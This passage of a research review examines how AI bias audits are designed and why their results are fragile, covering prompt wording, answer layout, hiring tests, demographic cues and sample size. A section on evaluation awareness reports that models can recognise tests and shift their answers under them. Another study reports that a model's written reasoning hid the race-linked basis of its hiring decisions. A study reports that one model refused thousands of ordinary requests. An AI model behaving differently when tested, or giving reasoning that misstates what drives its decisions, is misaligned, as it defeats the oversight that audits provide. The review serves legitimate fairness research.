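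Another method is an equivalence test, which asks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. The researcher sets a margin in advance and checks whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely within it. For hiring ratings, the margin was 0.090 points, the advantage for Black-named applicants in FairFund-Bench. Vohra and Ravikiran estimated an advantage of 0.047 points with a standard error of 0.023, so

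upper end of the interval ≈ 0.047 + 1.645 × 0.023 ≈ 0.085

This is just inside the margin. The test rules out an advantage as large as the published one, but an advantage half that size is quite plausible, since four of the five models showed a difference in that direction.

The lending ratings also favoured Black-named applicants, by 0.045 points, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074. The p-value is about 0.002, which would be significant in a single test. With 36 tests, however, the smallest p-value generally has to be below 0.05 / 36, or about 0.0014. The fact that no comparison survived correction therefore doesn't mean there was no sign of a difference.

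The original hiring rankings were too imprecise for an equivalence test to succeed. Vohra and Ravikiran disclose that they collected another 12,000 ranked applications after seeing that result. The combined data rule out a Black–White difference of more than 0.052 positions, which is within their margin of 0.067. But the margin comes from the published penalty for Asian names, and the combined result is for Black names, so it does not directly rule out the Asian penalty in hiring.

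The study could have missed a larger gap in the lending and triage rankings. The smallest difference it had an 80 percent chance of detecting was 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage. If patients with Black names dropped one place in every tenth triage ranking, the study would probably miss it. The result also applies only to rankings that allow ties. Earlier audits forced models to put identical applications in order, which may explain part of the reversal they found.

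### Wording, task and scoring

The wording test by Vohra and Ravikiran covered only hiring and two new versions of each instruction. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) varied the prompt much more widely, using 401 templates to test whether eight models endorse 200 stereotypes. Stereotype endorsement is a different measure from a callback gap, but the results show how unstable a bias score can be.

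In one experiment, Gan and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with a statement, using five wordings that meant the same thing. The answer changed at least once in 17.1 percent of cases. Some of these changes were noise, because answers also vary when the prompt is identical. With three attempts in each condition, answers changed in 10.5 percent of cases with different wordings and 6.3 percent with identical ones, so wording accounted for about 4 percentage points. Each model's overall bias score still varied by 5 to 14 points across the five wordings.

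The ranking of the models was mostly stable across wordings but not across tasks. Gan and colleagues turned the same statements into four kinds of task, and 9 of the 28 pairs of models changed order at least once. Some of these models had nearly equal scores, but for five pairs there was clear evidence that one model was less biased in one task and the other was less biased in another. A company that wants the less biased of two models could therefore pick a different one depending on the task.

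Gan and colleagues recommend spreading a test over many prompts. With 200 responses per model in both cases, the result from a single template differed from the average over 360 templates by 10.6 points, while the result from a random selection of templates differed by 1.9. However, that average gives equal weight to 18 conditions, some of which ask the model to play a role such as a military expert, and this weighting does not reflect how people use the models. If a vendor's hiring tool always sends the same prompt, the test should use that prompt. Testing other prompts then shows how much the result might change if the vendor rewrote it.

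The layout of the answers also affects bias scores. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 layouts on 13 models. The layouts listed the answer options in different styles, or not at all, and asked for the explanation before or after the answer. On BBQ, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, layout explained 55 to 61 percent of the variation in bias scores for a typical model and topic. On another benchmark it explained 85 to 90 percent.

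Each of these percentages covers one model and one topic, so the only source of variation besides layout is the randomness between five repeated runs. With 22 layouts and 110 runs, layout's share would be about 21 / 109, or 19 percent, by chance alone. Tang and colleagues also report that bias scores can change direction between layouts and that, for the model GLM 4.7 Flash, they differ by a factor of up to 57. That factor comes from the topic of physical appearance, where the model scored +0.122 in one layout and −0.002 in another on a scale from −1 to 1, so the bias vanished rather than reversed. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, no BBQ topic changed sign between the score furthest from zero and the score nearest to it.

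Even with comparable prompts, the scoring method can change the ranking. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) compared five older models with three common methods, using the same nationalities throughout. Llama-3.1-8B came last on BBQ, second when another model judged the answers and third when a classifier measured how positive they were. It came last on BBQ partly because it was cautious. One BBQ story describes a British guest who was rude at a party, and the model replied that the question of who is a rude guest could not be answered. BBQ counts that reply as an error, although being rude at one party does not show that someone is a rude person. The model that judged the answers was also one of the five being compared, which could bias the results.

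### Replacing test questions with conversations

Tang and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop relying on answers to test questions and measure how models behave in conversation. Their framework, MAC-Fairness, has two copies of the same model discuss a benchmark question. One copy receives an identity, for example "You are a Black physician", and the other receives none. Each gives an answer, reads what both said in the previous round and answers again. The researchers look only at rounds that follow a disagreement and calculate

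shift rate = share of disagreements after which a copy adopts the other's previous answer

Suppose a copy yields in 30 percent of disagreements when it plays a White physician and in 24 percent when it plays a Black one. The difference of 6 percentage points measures unequal treatment, regardless of which answer is correct or biased.

Tang and colleagues collected 8 million transcripts from eight open-weight models and looked for effects that were significant on all three of their benchmarks. Giving a copy of a model an identity had such an effect in 10 of 48 model-identity combinations, and each time the copy gave way less often. In six direct comparisons, a copy that played a Black, older or female person gave way less often than one that played a White, young or male person. One model, GLM 4.7 Flash, was more easily persuaded by a partner identified as Black than by one identified as White.

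Requiring the same result on three benchmarks is a good safeguard against flukes. But all the conversations used a single layout, which showed no answer options and put the explanation before the answer. Tang and colleagues argue that any effect of the layout cancels out because both sides of each comparison use the same layout. This is true only if the layout affects every identity equally, and their own results on test questions give reason to doubt that. Repeating some of the conversations in other layouts would show whether the new measure is more stable than the one it is meant to replace.

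Conversations between two copies of a model differ from deployment because they involve no user, product or decision about anyone. The identity being tested belongs to the character the model plays, whereas in a hiring tool it belongs to the applicant. It is also unclear who is harmed if a model holds its position longer when it plays a Black physician. How long a model holds its position may be a useful measure for products in which several models exchange messages before a decision, but researchers would still have to show that it predicts what happens to the people those decisions affect.

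### When a model recognises a test

Test recognition, in which a model identifies a prompt as a test, may change the model's answer. A prompt can have a similar effect merely by resembling tests in the model's training data. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six open models from 2023 and 2024 prompts about people with features such as a moustache or long hair, and measured how likely each model was to use "he", "she" or "they". When the prompt mentioned gender or included a typical test instruction, "they" became more likely and "he" less likely. Gao and Kreiss also made gender more prominent in two published bias tests, which shifted the scores and sometimes reversed them.

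The shift was larger when the researchers counted the pronouns the models chose than when they measured each pronoun's probability. For example, if "he" falls from 51 to 49 percent and "they" rises from 49 to 51, the probabilities barely change, but a model that always picks the most likely word switches from "he" to "they".

The models may simply have learned that texts about gender bias tend to use neutral pronouns, and Gao and Kreiss do not claim that the models knew about the test. Some prompts also changed the question, for instance by asking for a "gendered pronoun" instead of a "word", so the shift is not purely a reaction to prompts that look like a test.

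Newer models can often identify tests when someone asks them to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models sort records of tests from records of real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Choosing the best questions for each model, instead of using a fixed set, raised the score by up to 0.08. The text itself also contained clues. Models tended to see real conversations with Claude models as more like deployment than those with GPT or Gemini models, even after Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages with new ones. The conversations used in log replay may therefore still contain such clues.

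A model that can identify a test when asked does not necessarily recognise one while answering. In the study by Vohra and Ravikiran, models labelled 70 percent of disguised bundles as fairness tests when the question offered that option, but only 2 percent when they had to describe the purpose themselves. The multiple-choice rate was even higher for placebo bundles, which contained no racial comparison. Reports that a model recognised a test should always include the question the researchers asked.

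Researchers disagree about whether recognizing a test changes a model's answers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt mentioned a bet under which the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain number, and to a bad one otherwise. Other prompts reversed the condition. Most models tended to give estimates that helped the good cause. This bias shrank greatly when the prompt began with a sentence saying it was part of an evaluation "designed to test your behavior". It fell almost to zero in Claude Opus 4.7 and changed direction in Gemini 3.1 Pro. If demographic bias responds in the same way, a test that models recognize could miss it. But this bias concerned good causes, not groups of people, and the added sentence may have worked as a request to be careful.

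Other researchers altered what the model writes about being tested instead of what the user tells it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that open-weight reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have a limited effect on their benchmark answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises the same work as showing at most small effects when researchers add such statements to a model's reasoning or remove them. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also reports that Aranguri and Bloom found that such statements made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on one safety benchmark.

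These findings may be compatible, because a model can react to signs of a test without writing anything about them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes another experiment, in which researchers trained models on documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer, although they never mentioned being tested. If models rarely mention being tested during a fairness test, that is therefore only weak evidence that signs of the test didn't affect their answers.

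A researcher can check this by adding an evaluation note to a random half of the matched pairs and seeing whether the callback gap changes. Sending the two applications of a pair in separate requests also helps. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked an open question about requests with a single application, the models described almost none of them as fairness tests.

### A procedure for the retail chain

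The retail chain from the earlier example, whose recruiters phone applicants rated 7 or higher out of 10, could test its screening tool for a racial gap as follows.

1. **Set the smallest gap that matters before collecting data.** The chain has already chosen 1 percentage point, based on the harm to applicants. This is better than borrowing a margin from an earlier study, whose result may have nothing to do with what counts as harm here. If the true gap is zero and 5.8 percent of pairs are discordant, as in the GPT-3.5-turbo test, an equivalence test with 80 percent power needs about (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.058 / 0.01², or roughly 5,000 pairs.

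2. **Choose one main format and several others as checks.** The main format should be the tool's own prompt and rating, with the cut-off at 7. The checks could include a yes-or-no question, two rewordings, and an explanation before or after the rating.

3. **Rotate names and order.** Every application should appear under names from both groups. If the tool shows the model several applications at once, each group should appear equally often in each position. The chain should also confirm that both groups have equally strong applications in every subset it analyses.

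4. **Run a placebo.** The chain sends some applications under two names from the same group, and others twice under the same name. If the verdict changes as often in these pairs as in the Black–White pairs, the discordant pairs alone are no evidence of a reaction to race. A consistent gap between made-up groups would point to a fault in the design.

5. **Plant an effect.** In a copy of the results from 5,000 pairs, the chain changes 50 approvals of Black-named applicants to rejections. The analysis should now show a gap exactly 1 point more favourable to White-coded names. To check that the model reads the applications at all, the chain can also remove a required qualification from some of them and see whether their ratings fall.

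6. **Compare the whole interval with the margin.** If the 90 percent interval lies between −1 and +1, the chain can rule out a gap that matters under the conditions of the test. If the interval lies entirely above +1 or below −1, there is such a gap. If it crosses either limit, the question is still open and the chain needs more pairs. Where the formats disagree, the chain should publish the result for each one and base its claim about the tool on the format that the tool uses.

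## Making tasks and inputs resemble real use

A bias test can be free of instrument effects and still use a task that doesn't reflect how people use the model. Many benchmarks have models finish a sentence of two or three words, whereas people ask models to write stories, prepare lessons and assess job applications. Some researchers have compared short tasks with longer ones, or added realistic details to a simple hiring test to see whether the gap between groups changed.

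### Short sentences and longer texts

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) compares a standard gender benchmark with three ordinary writing tasks. The benchmark gives the model an occupation followed by "is", as in "accountant is", and measures how much probability the model assigns to male words such as "he" and female words such as "she" as the next word. The writing tasks ask for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have the occupation, a profile of a fictional user to help product designers, and a paragraph for someone learning English. The researchers used 40 occupations, half with mostly male workers and half with mostly female ones, and generated 30 or 64 texts for each, depending on the model. They counted a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male.

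They scored each task in three ways. If *m* is the male share for an occupation and *f* the female share, then

neutrality = average of |*m* − *f*|

skew = average of (*m* − *f*)

stereotype = average of (share matching the occupation's majority gender − share contradicting it)

Two invented models show why one score is not enough.

| Invented model | Nurse texts about men (%) | Mechanic texts about men (%) | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
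|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows stereotypes | 10 | 90 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Writes mostly about men | 90 | 90 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Seven models had scores on both the benchmark and the longer tasks. The next table gives the rank correlations between benchmark and longer-task scores. A value of 1 means the models rank in the same order on both, and −1 means the order is reversed.

| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
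|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. The benchmark also didn't help in choosing a model. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one looked least biased on all three benchmark scores, but it was the least biased in only three of the nine longer evaluations, the number random picks would get right on average. Among all seven models, the benchmark's choice was wrong in all nine evaluations. Random picks would be right about once on average, and would be wrong in all nine about 25 percent of the time.

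This is weaker evidence than it may seem. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The models are also old and come from only two families, Llama 2 (three models) and Google's Flan-PaLM (four). Lum and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Mixtral on the longer tasks but couldn't run the benchmark on them without their word probabilities. They also counted the lowest skew as the least biased even when it was negative, so a model that wrote almost exclusively about women would have come out best. The study gives no reason to trust the benchmark as a guide to longer texts, but it doesn't prove that short tests never predict longer ones.

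The longer tasks did not predict each other either, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.18 when averaged over the three scores. Replacing sentence completion with a more lifelike task therefore would not solve the problem. Lum and colleagues say that a teacher who worries about gender in language exercises would have to test that exact use. They describe their own tasks as closer to real use but not validated for it. They tried ten wordings of each task on the Llama 2 models, but did not test prompts as varied as those real users write.

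### Adding an employer to a hiring test

Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that adding a few paragraphs about the employer to a hiring prompt can turn a negligible gap between demographic groups into a large one. They took 111 real résumés from information technology, varied the names and pronouns to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on the principles of fair hiring. The results below are averages over the four instructions.

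These instructions seemed to work with simple prompts, where racial gaps in four open-weight models were at most about 2 points. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. The commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Claude Sonnet, responded to further changes as follows.

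| Prompt | Answer format | Racial gap in the commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Yes or no | Near zero |
| With Meta's description | Yes or no | 6 to 9 points in favour of Black candidates |
| With Meta's description | Brief reasoning, then yes or no | None measurable |
| With Meta's description and a rule to accept only the top 10 percent | Brief reasoning, then yes or no | In favour of Black candidates again |

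The largest gap in any setting was 12 points, or 15 with one anti-bias instruction. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir had similar effects. The gap was about as large after the researchers deleted a passage on Meta's page about people from varied backgrounds, wording that might have prompted the models to favour minorities. It is still unclear what in the added text causes the gap.

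The effect also appeared without names. In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added one line about membership of a college's alumni network. Open-weight models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Colleges also differ in other ways, including prestige, so this comparison isolates race less well than changing names does. The finding still matters for employers who hide applicants' names and assume that the model can then no longer infer their race.

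The models' written reasoning gave no sign of the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity on 63 résumés, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender in these cases. For example, it accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé. In both answers it listed long experience as a strength and a government background as a concern, but it concluded that her skills were transferable and that he lacked experience at a modern technology company. Some of the 63 changes may have been noise, in which case there was no bias to mention, but noise would not favour one group by the 10 or 11 points found in this test. A reviewer reading the explanations one by one would probably find them all reasonable.

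Karvonen and Marks also tried a correction inside the model. A model represents each piece of text it reads as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, and treated the difference as a direction that stands for race. They then moved the model's numbers to the midpoint along that direction at every step, and did the same for gender. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, usually below 1, while scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The correction also raised the share of candidates Gemma-3 12B accepted in the realistic setting from 54 to 67 percent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the removal of bias, but closing a 12-point gap between two equally large groups can account for at most 6 of those 13 points. An employer who rents a closed model cannot make this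 correction, because it requires access to the model's internals.

### Why a later study found almost no gap

In 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran found a Black–White difference of only 0.2 points in yes-or-no hiring decisions. One possible explanation is that developers have reduced the bias since the 2024 and 2025 models that Karvonen and Marks used. The results of Gao and colleagues only partly fit this explanation. GPT-5.4-mini has a gap near zero, but GLM-5.1, released a month later, still favours Black-coded names by 1.6 points.

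Context may also explain the gaps, since Karvonen and Marks found large ones only after they added details about the employer or a demand to be selective. They also put an anti-bias instruction in every prompt, so their results don't show whether that instruction contributed to the gaps.

Selectivity can change the gap in acceptance rates even if the model's preference stays the same. Suppose applicants' scores follow a normal curve and a name shifts the score by 0.2 standard deviations. If 95 percent of applicants pass, few are close enough to the cut-off for the name to matter, and the gap is about 2 points. If 40 percent pass, the same shift produces a gap of almost 8 points. This matters here because the open-weight models accepted 86 to 95 percent of candidates in the simple setting and only 40 to 83 percent in the realistic one.

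For Mistral Small 24B, the acceptance rate fell from 87 to 40 percent. Under the same assumption, that drop would widen a 2-point gap to about 3.6 points, but the observed gap was 11 points. Selectivity therefore probably explains part of the increase, and the company's description seems to have had a separate effect.

The easiest way to test the first explanation is to rerun the original prompts on newer models, since Karvonen and Marks published their code and data. If the gap disappears with nothing else changed, the newer models explain the difference between the two studies. If the gap persists, the difference comes from the prompts or the applications. To find out which part matters, a researcher would test all sixteen combinations of the following factors with the same résumés and names.

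| Factor | First version | Second version | What would point to this factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model generation | Models from 2024 and 2025 | Models from 2026 | The gap differs between generations under the same prompt |
| Employer | Job title only | Job title and company description | The gap changes when equal shares advance |
| Selectivity | 90 percent advance | 10 percent advance | The gap changes when the prompt stays the same |
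| Anti-bias instruction | Absent | Present | The gap changes when only the instruction does |

To vary selectivity, it is better to have the model rate every résumé and then set the cut-off so that exactly 90 or 10 percent advance than to tell it to accept the top 10 percent. That instruction changes the prompt, and the model may not follow it. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone when it received this rule. A forced choice also fixes the rate. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) had 22 models choose between two matched CVs for one job, so half of the candidates always advanced, and showed each pair twice with the names swapped.

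Such an experiment is feasible if the effects are as large as those in the 2025 study. If 20 percent of pairs are discordant, detecting a 5-point difference between two gaps with 80 percent power requires 7.84 × (0.2 + 0.2) / 0.05², or about 1,250 pairs in each condition.

### The mix of people and the mix of jobs

A realistic test needs a realistic mix of cases as well as realistic prompts. Many researchers balance their test sets so that every group is the same size and has the same proportion of successful outcomes. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how this affects fairness results. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of people from census data and asked it to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. One test set of 512 people had equal numbers of high and low earners from each group. Another was a random sample of the same size, which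 kept the natural proportions. The researchers repeated both tests three times and compared eight ways of reducing bias with a version that used none.

| Gap between groups (points) | Sex, balanced set | Sex, natural set | Race, balanced set | Race, natural set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to be high earners | 7.4 | 16.2 | 5.7 | 11.5 |
| Share of actual high earners whom the model recognised | 9.3 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 17.2 |

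For the eight bias-reduction methods, the gap in the first row was on average 138 percent larger on the natural sets. Li and colleagues conclude that balanced tests make models look fairer than they would be in practice. That is right for the first row, but the model need not have treated anyone differently, as a simple formula shows:

selection rate = share qualified × approval rate of the qualified + share unqualified × approval rate of the unqualified

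Suppose a model approves 80 percent of qualified people and 10 percent of unqualified people in both groups. If half of each group is qualified, the model approves 45 percent of each group. If 30 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B are qualified, it approves 31 percent of A and 17 percent of B. The gap in approval rates grows from 0 to 14 points, although the model's error rates are the same in both groups.

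The second row avoids this problem by comparing only people who really are high earners. On the natural set, that gap did not grow for sex but nearly doubled for race, though some of the increase may be chance. A random sample of 512 people includes few high earners from the smaller group, and Li and colleagues averaged absolute differences, so random error can only raise the average when the true gap is zero. A balanced set gives more precise error rates for small groups, but estimating disparate impact requires the natural proportions. If the real proportions are known, a researcher can collect a balanced set and weight it afterwards to match them.

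The mix of jobs in a test can hide a bias completely. In their preregistration, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, researchers at Bocconi University planned to study models that write job applications and models that screen them, because websites now offer both services. In their paper, *Automating inequality?* (PNAS, November 2026), six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random, and models then assessed the résumés. The average gender gap in screening scores was close to zero.

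Within individual occupations, however, the models penalised whichever gender is in the minority, according to Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, who comments on the study in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). In the most segregated occupations, scores differed by about 2.7 percent. Where fewer than 10 percent of workers are women, a female applicant was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening. Recommended pay differed by 1.6 percent on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000.

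An average over 98 occupations does not describe any particular employer. If the résumés were divided evenly, each occupation contributed 360, regardless of how many people work in it. Weighting each occupation by its share of use, as in the formula for the deployed gap, would give a better national average, but a haulage company would still need the result for truck drivers. Carrasco Farré draws the same conclusion for regulators and recommends auditing hiring systems separately for each occupation.

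Two other studies found a similar pattern with different inputs. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) used 332,044 real job advertisements and asked mid-sized open-source models whether to call back an equally qualified man or woman. Women had lower callback rates in male-dominated occupations and higher ones in occupations associated with women, although most models favoured men overall. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) constructed over 14,000 CVs to represent the Mexican labour market and changed only the name and stated gender. The same CV scored higher as a man's for truck-driving jobs and as a woman's for nursing jobs. The first study gave the models very little information about the candidates, and the second covered only six occupational categories but described candidates in detail. Because the studies agree despite these differences, the pattern is less likely to come from one kind of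 input.

Karvonen and Marks, however, found that models favoured women in information technology, where most workers are men. They tested only one field, used different models and always included an anti-bias instruction. That instruction doesn't obviously explain the contrast, because SMC España reports that asking for neutrality had almost no effect in the Bocconi study, though asking the models to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 percent. For now, nobody can infer the direction of a gender gap from the occupation alone.

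### Weighting results by the severity of harm

A company that uses one model for many purposes may want a single figure for its fairness. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, propose one that gives more weight to bias where it does more damage. They tested eight models on twelve datasets from nine areas of use. Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health receive a weight of 3. Education, recommendations and translation receive 2, and news summaries and general chatbots receive 1. Each dataset gives a fairness score between 0 and 1, and

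HALF score = 100 × sum of (weight × fairness score) / sum of weights

A model's score in one area does little to predict its score in another. GPT-4.1 scored 0.77 on film recommendations but 0.10 on one of the mental health datasets. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini beat the average of three standard commercial models by about 10 points in the areas with the most severe harms, but trailed it by about 13 in the middle group by severity. Low scores can have different causes. A small Llama model did badly on a dataset of messages about stress largely because it refused more than 6,200 requests, often when the text mentioned a teenager. Someone deciding whether to use that model would want to know that it refused to help some groups, which is a different fault from misjudging them.

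Mekky and colleagues' scores don't support their claim that weighting substantially changes the ranking of the models. They give Claude 4 an unweighted score of 76.3, but the plain average of its twelve printed scores is 60.9, almost the same as its weighted score of 60.7. When plain averages are used as the unweighted scores for all eight models, weighting only swaps second place with third and seventh with eighth. One reason is that half of the datasets belong to the most severe group, so they dominate even the plain average.

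HALF is a better simulation of deployment, but still a simulation. Its recruitment test pairs real, anonymised CVs with job descriptions, which is closer to hiring than a question about stereotypes. But the researchers inserted the identity cues themselves, and the test involves no vendor's software, user or decision. The general chatbot score relies on BBQ, the set of multiple-choice questions whose results depend heavily on the answer layout. Of the six elements of a claim about deployment, HALF specifies the task and ranks the harm, but leaves the population, product, decision and period open. The weights used in its average score are also a value judgment, as Mekky and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital choosing a model for medical decisions should look at the medical scores and ignore the average.

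### Choosing applications and building up the prompt

The retail chain could choose its test applications as follows.

1. Draw them at random from those received in the previous March to August, separately for each type of job. The chain can take extra applications for rare jobs, such as trainee manager, and reduce their weight later.

2. Keep the incomplete, badly formatted and very long ones. Karvonen and Marks left out nine of 120 résumés because they took up too much memory. If the screening tool cuts off long applications, the test should let it do so, since the lost text may matter more for some groups than for others.

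3. Change everything that belongs to the name, including the email address and pronouns. Other cues need a decision. An application that mentions Howard University sends a mixed signal under a distinctively White name, so the chain should analyse such applications separately.

4. If privacy rules forbid the use of real applications, build artificial ones from the frequencies in the chain's records. Anyone who uses a language model for this should assign race and gender only after it has written the text. In the Bocconi study, a classifier identified the assigned gender with 81 percent accuracy even after direct references had gone. Similarly, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Silicon Ceiling*, found that GPT gave women's résumés less experience and added signs of immigration, such as foreign education, to those with Asian and Hispanic names.

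5. Compare the ratings with those of real applicants. If 30 percent of real applicants score 7 or higher but 90 percent of the test applications do, the test will probably understate the gap, because too few applications are near the cut-off.

The chain can then run the same pairs through prompts that differ in one element at a time. In the invented example below, negative gaps favour applicants with Black-coded names.

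| Company description | Instruction to be selective | Gap (points, invented) |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | −2 |
| No | Yes | −1 |
| Yes | Yes | −8 |

Someone who tested each addition separately would expect a gap of −3 with both. The actual gap is −8, so the combination accounts for another −5 points. Such an interaction is plausible because asking for reasoning removed the gap in the commercial models until the top-10-percent rule brought it back. Measuring an interaction also takes more data than measuring a single gap, because the estimate combines the errors of four gaps. If 20 percent of pairs are discordant, detecting a 5-point interaction requires about 2,500 pairs in each of the four conditions, and detecting a 1-point interaction requires 25 times as many.

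With many elements, there are soon too many combinations to test. The chain should then start from the complete prompt that its tool actually sends and remove one element at a time. The result for the complete prompt is the one that applies to the chain's applicants, and the other results help explain it. For example, if removing the company description shrinks the gap from −8 to −1, the vendor knows to change that description first, and the chain can repeat the test afterward.

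## Representing users and the ways a model learns who they are

Most of the tests described so far use a list of names to represent each group. This suits hiring tools, because nearly every application includes a name, but a chatbot user may never give one. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* reports that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15 percent of chats at the time. The model may instead learn about users from their dialect, the topics they raise, their earlier messages, or facts the product stored from previous chats. One user might mention being a Black woman in the first message, another might reveal it only through phrasing, and a third might give no sign.

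Two large studies from 2026 suggest that the way a model learns a user's group matters, because different cues for the same group can change its answers in different ways.

### One group, several cues

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of signalling race or gender to a model that gives advice. The questions were whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to request, and whether someone had broken the law. The correct answer never depended on the user's race or gender, and the models had to reply with yes, no or a number. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B. They also asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts.

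| Cue | What the model received | Versions of each question | Black-cued users whom Llama recognised as Black (%) | Same for GPT-5.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | A memory note with a first name, such as Tyrone | 600 | 5–11 | 9–36 |
| Dialect | The question rewritten in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) | 1 | 14.5 | 9.7 |
| Conversation history | An earlier chat by a real person from the group | 400 | Under 2 | Under 2 |
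| Explicit label | A memory note such as "User is a Black male" | 23 | 99.4 | 99.3 |

The 14.8 million prompts consist of 1,024 versions of each of 14,440 questions. They are much less varied than a reader might expect from that total, because the questions come from 185 symptoms, 100 job profiles and 197 legal situations.

For each question, Tonneau and colleagues measured how far a cue moved the model's answer from the one it gave without a cue. They then correlated these shifts between cues for the same group. A correlation of 1 means that two cues move the answers in the same pattern across questions. The shifts from three separate lists of names correlated at about 0.99. Names correlated with explicit labels at 0.84, conversation histories with the other cues at about 0.7, and dialect with the other cues at only 0.49.

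The kind of cue mattered more than the group it signalled. Shifts in answers for Black and White users under the same cue correlated at 0.98, but shifts for the same group under different cues correlated at 0.66. Part of this may come from the format, because the comparison prompt had no memory note or earlier chat. Testing a neutral note, such as one about the weather, would show how much any added text changes the answers.

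The cues also led to different conclusions about bias. Tonneau and colleagues divided the average result for Black users by the average for White users in each of the nine combinations of model and task. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1 with confidence intervals that did not overlap. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, for example, results from some cues suggested that the model favoured Black users and results from others that it favoured White users. Cues also disagreed in this way for gender. Two cues can meet this criterion even if one of the ratios is indistinguishable from 1, so some of the eight reversals may be cases where one cue produced a gap and another produced none.

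A single cue disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap in 32.4 percent of cases for race and 22.6 percent for gender. Dialect and conversation history disagreed most often, and names rarely did. Agreeing with the majority doesn't make names more accurate, because the majority may be wrong about how the model treats real users.

One reason for the disagreement is that models often don't infer a user's identity from a cue. GPT-5.2 suggested a salary $1,239 higher when it inferred that a user was Black rather than White, while the race the researchers signalled made no significant difference. In Llama, the same inference went with a salary $427 higher. But a cue can also affect a model's answers without that inference. OLMo2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet its dialect gaps were the largest of any model, with ratios from 0.92 to 1.08. It may have responded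 to the style of the text. The dialect prompts had no White-coded counterpart, so Tonneau and colleagues compared them with questions in standard English, and informality may explain some of the gap.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) only seems to contradict this, because it correlates the answers themselves, not the shifts. It reports correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between six cues, based on 10.5 million responses from seven models. But a question that almost always gets a yes will get one under every cue, which raises the correlation.

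Conclusions about bias varied just as much. Weeber and colleagues looked for significant differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and characteristic (age, gender or race). A name in the system prompt, which holds a product's standing instructions, produced such differences in one of the 24. A statement like "I am Black" in the user's own message produced them in 20, and human conversation histories produced them in nine. Another cue revealed exactly the same differences in only two of those nine.

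The result for histories rests on few conversations, since Weeber and colleagues used five per group and did not control their topics. Suppose each earlier conversation shifts a model's rate of yes answers by its own random amount, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, whoever wrote it. With five conversations per group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

√(5² / 5 + 5² / 5) ≈ 3.2 points

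so a gap of 6 points could easily be chance. Asking more questions after the same ten conversations would not help. With 50 per group, the standard error falls to 1 point.

### Using a dialect and stating an identity

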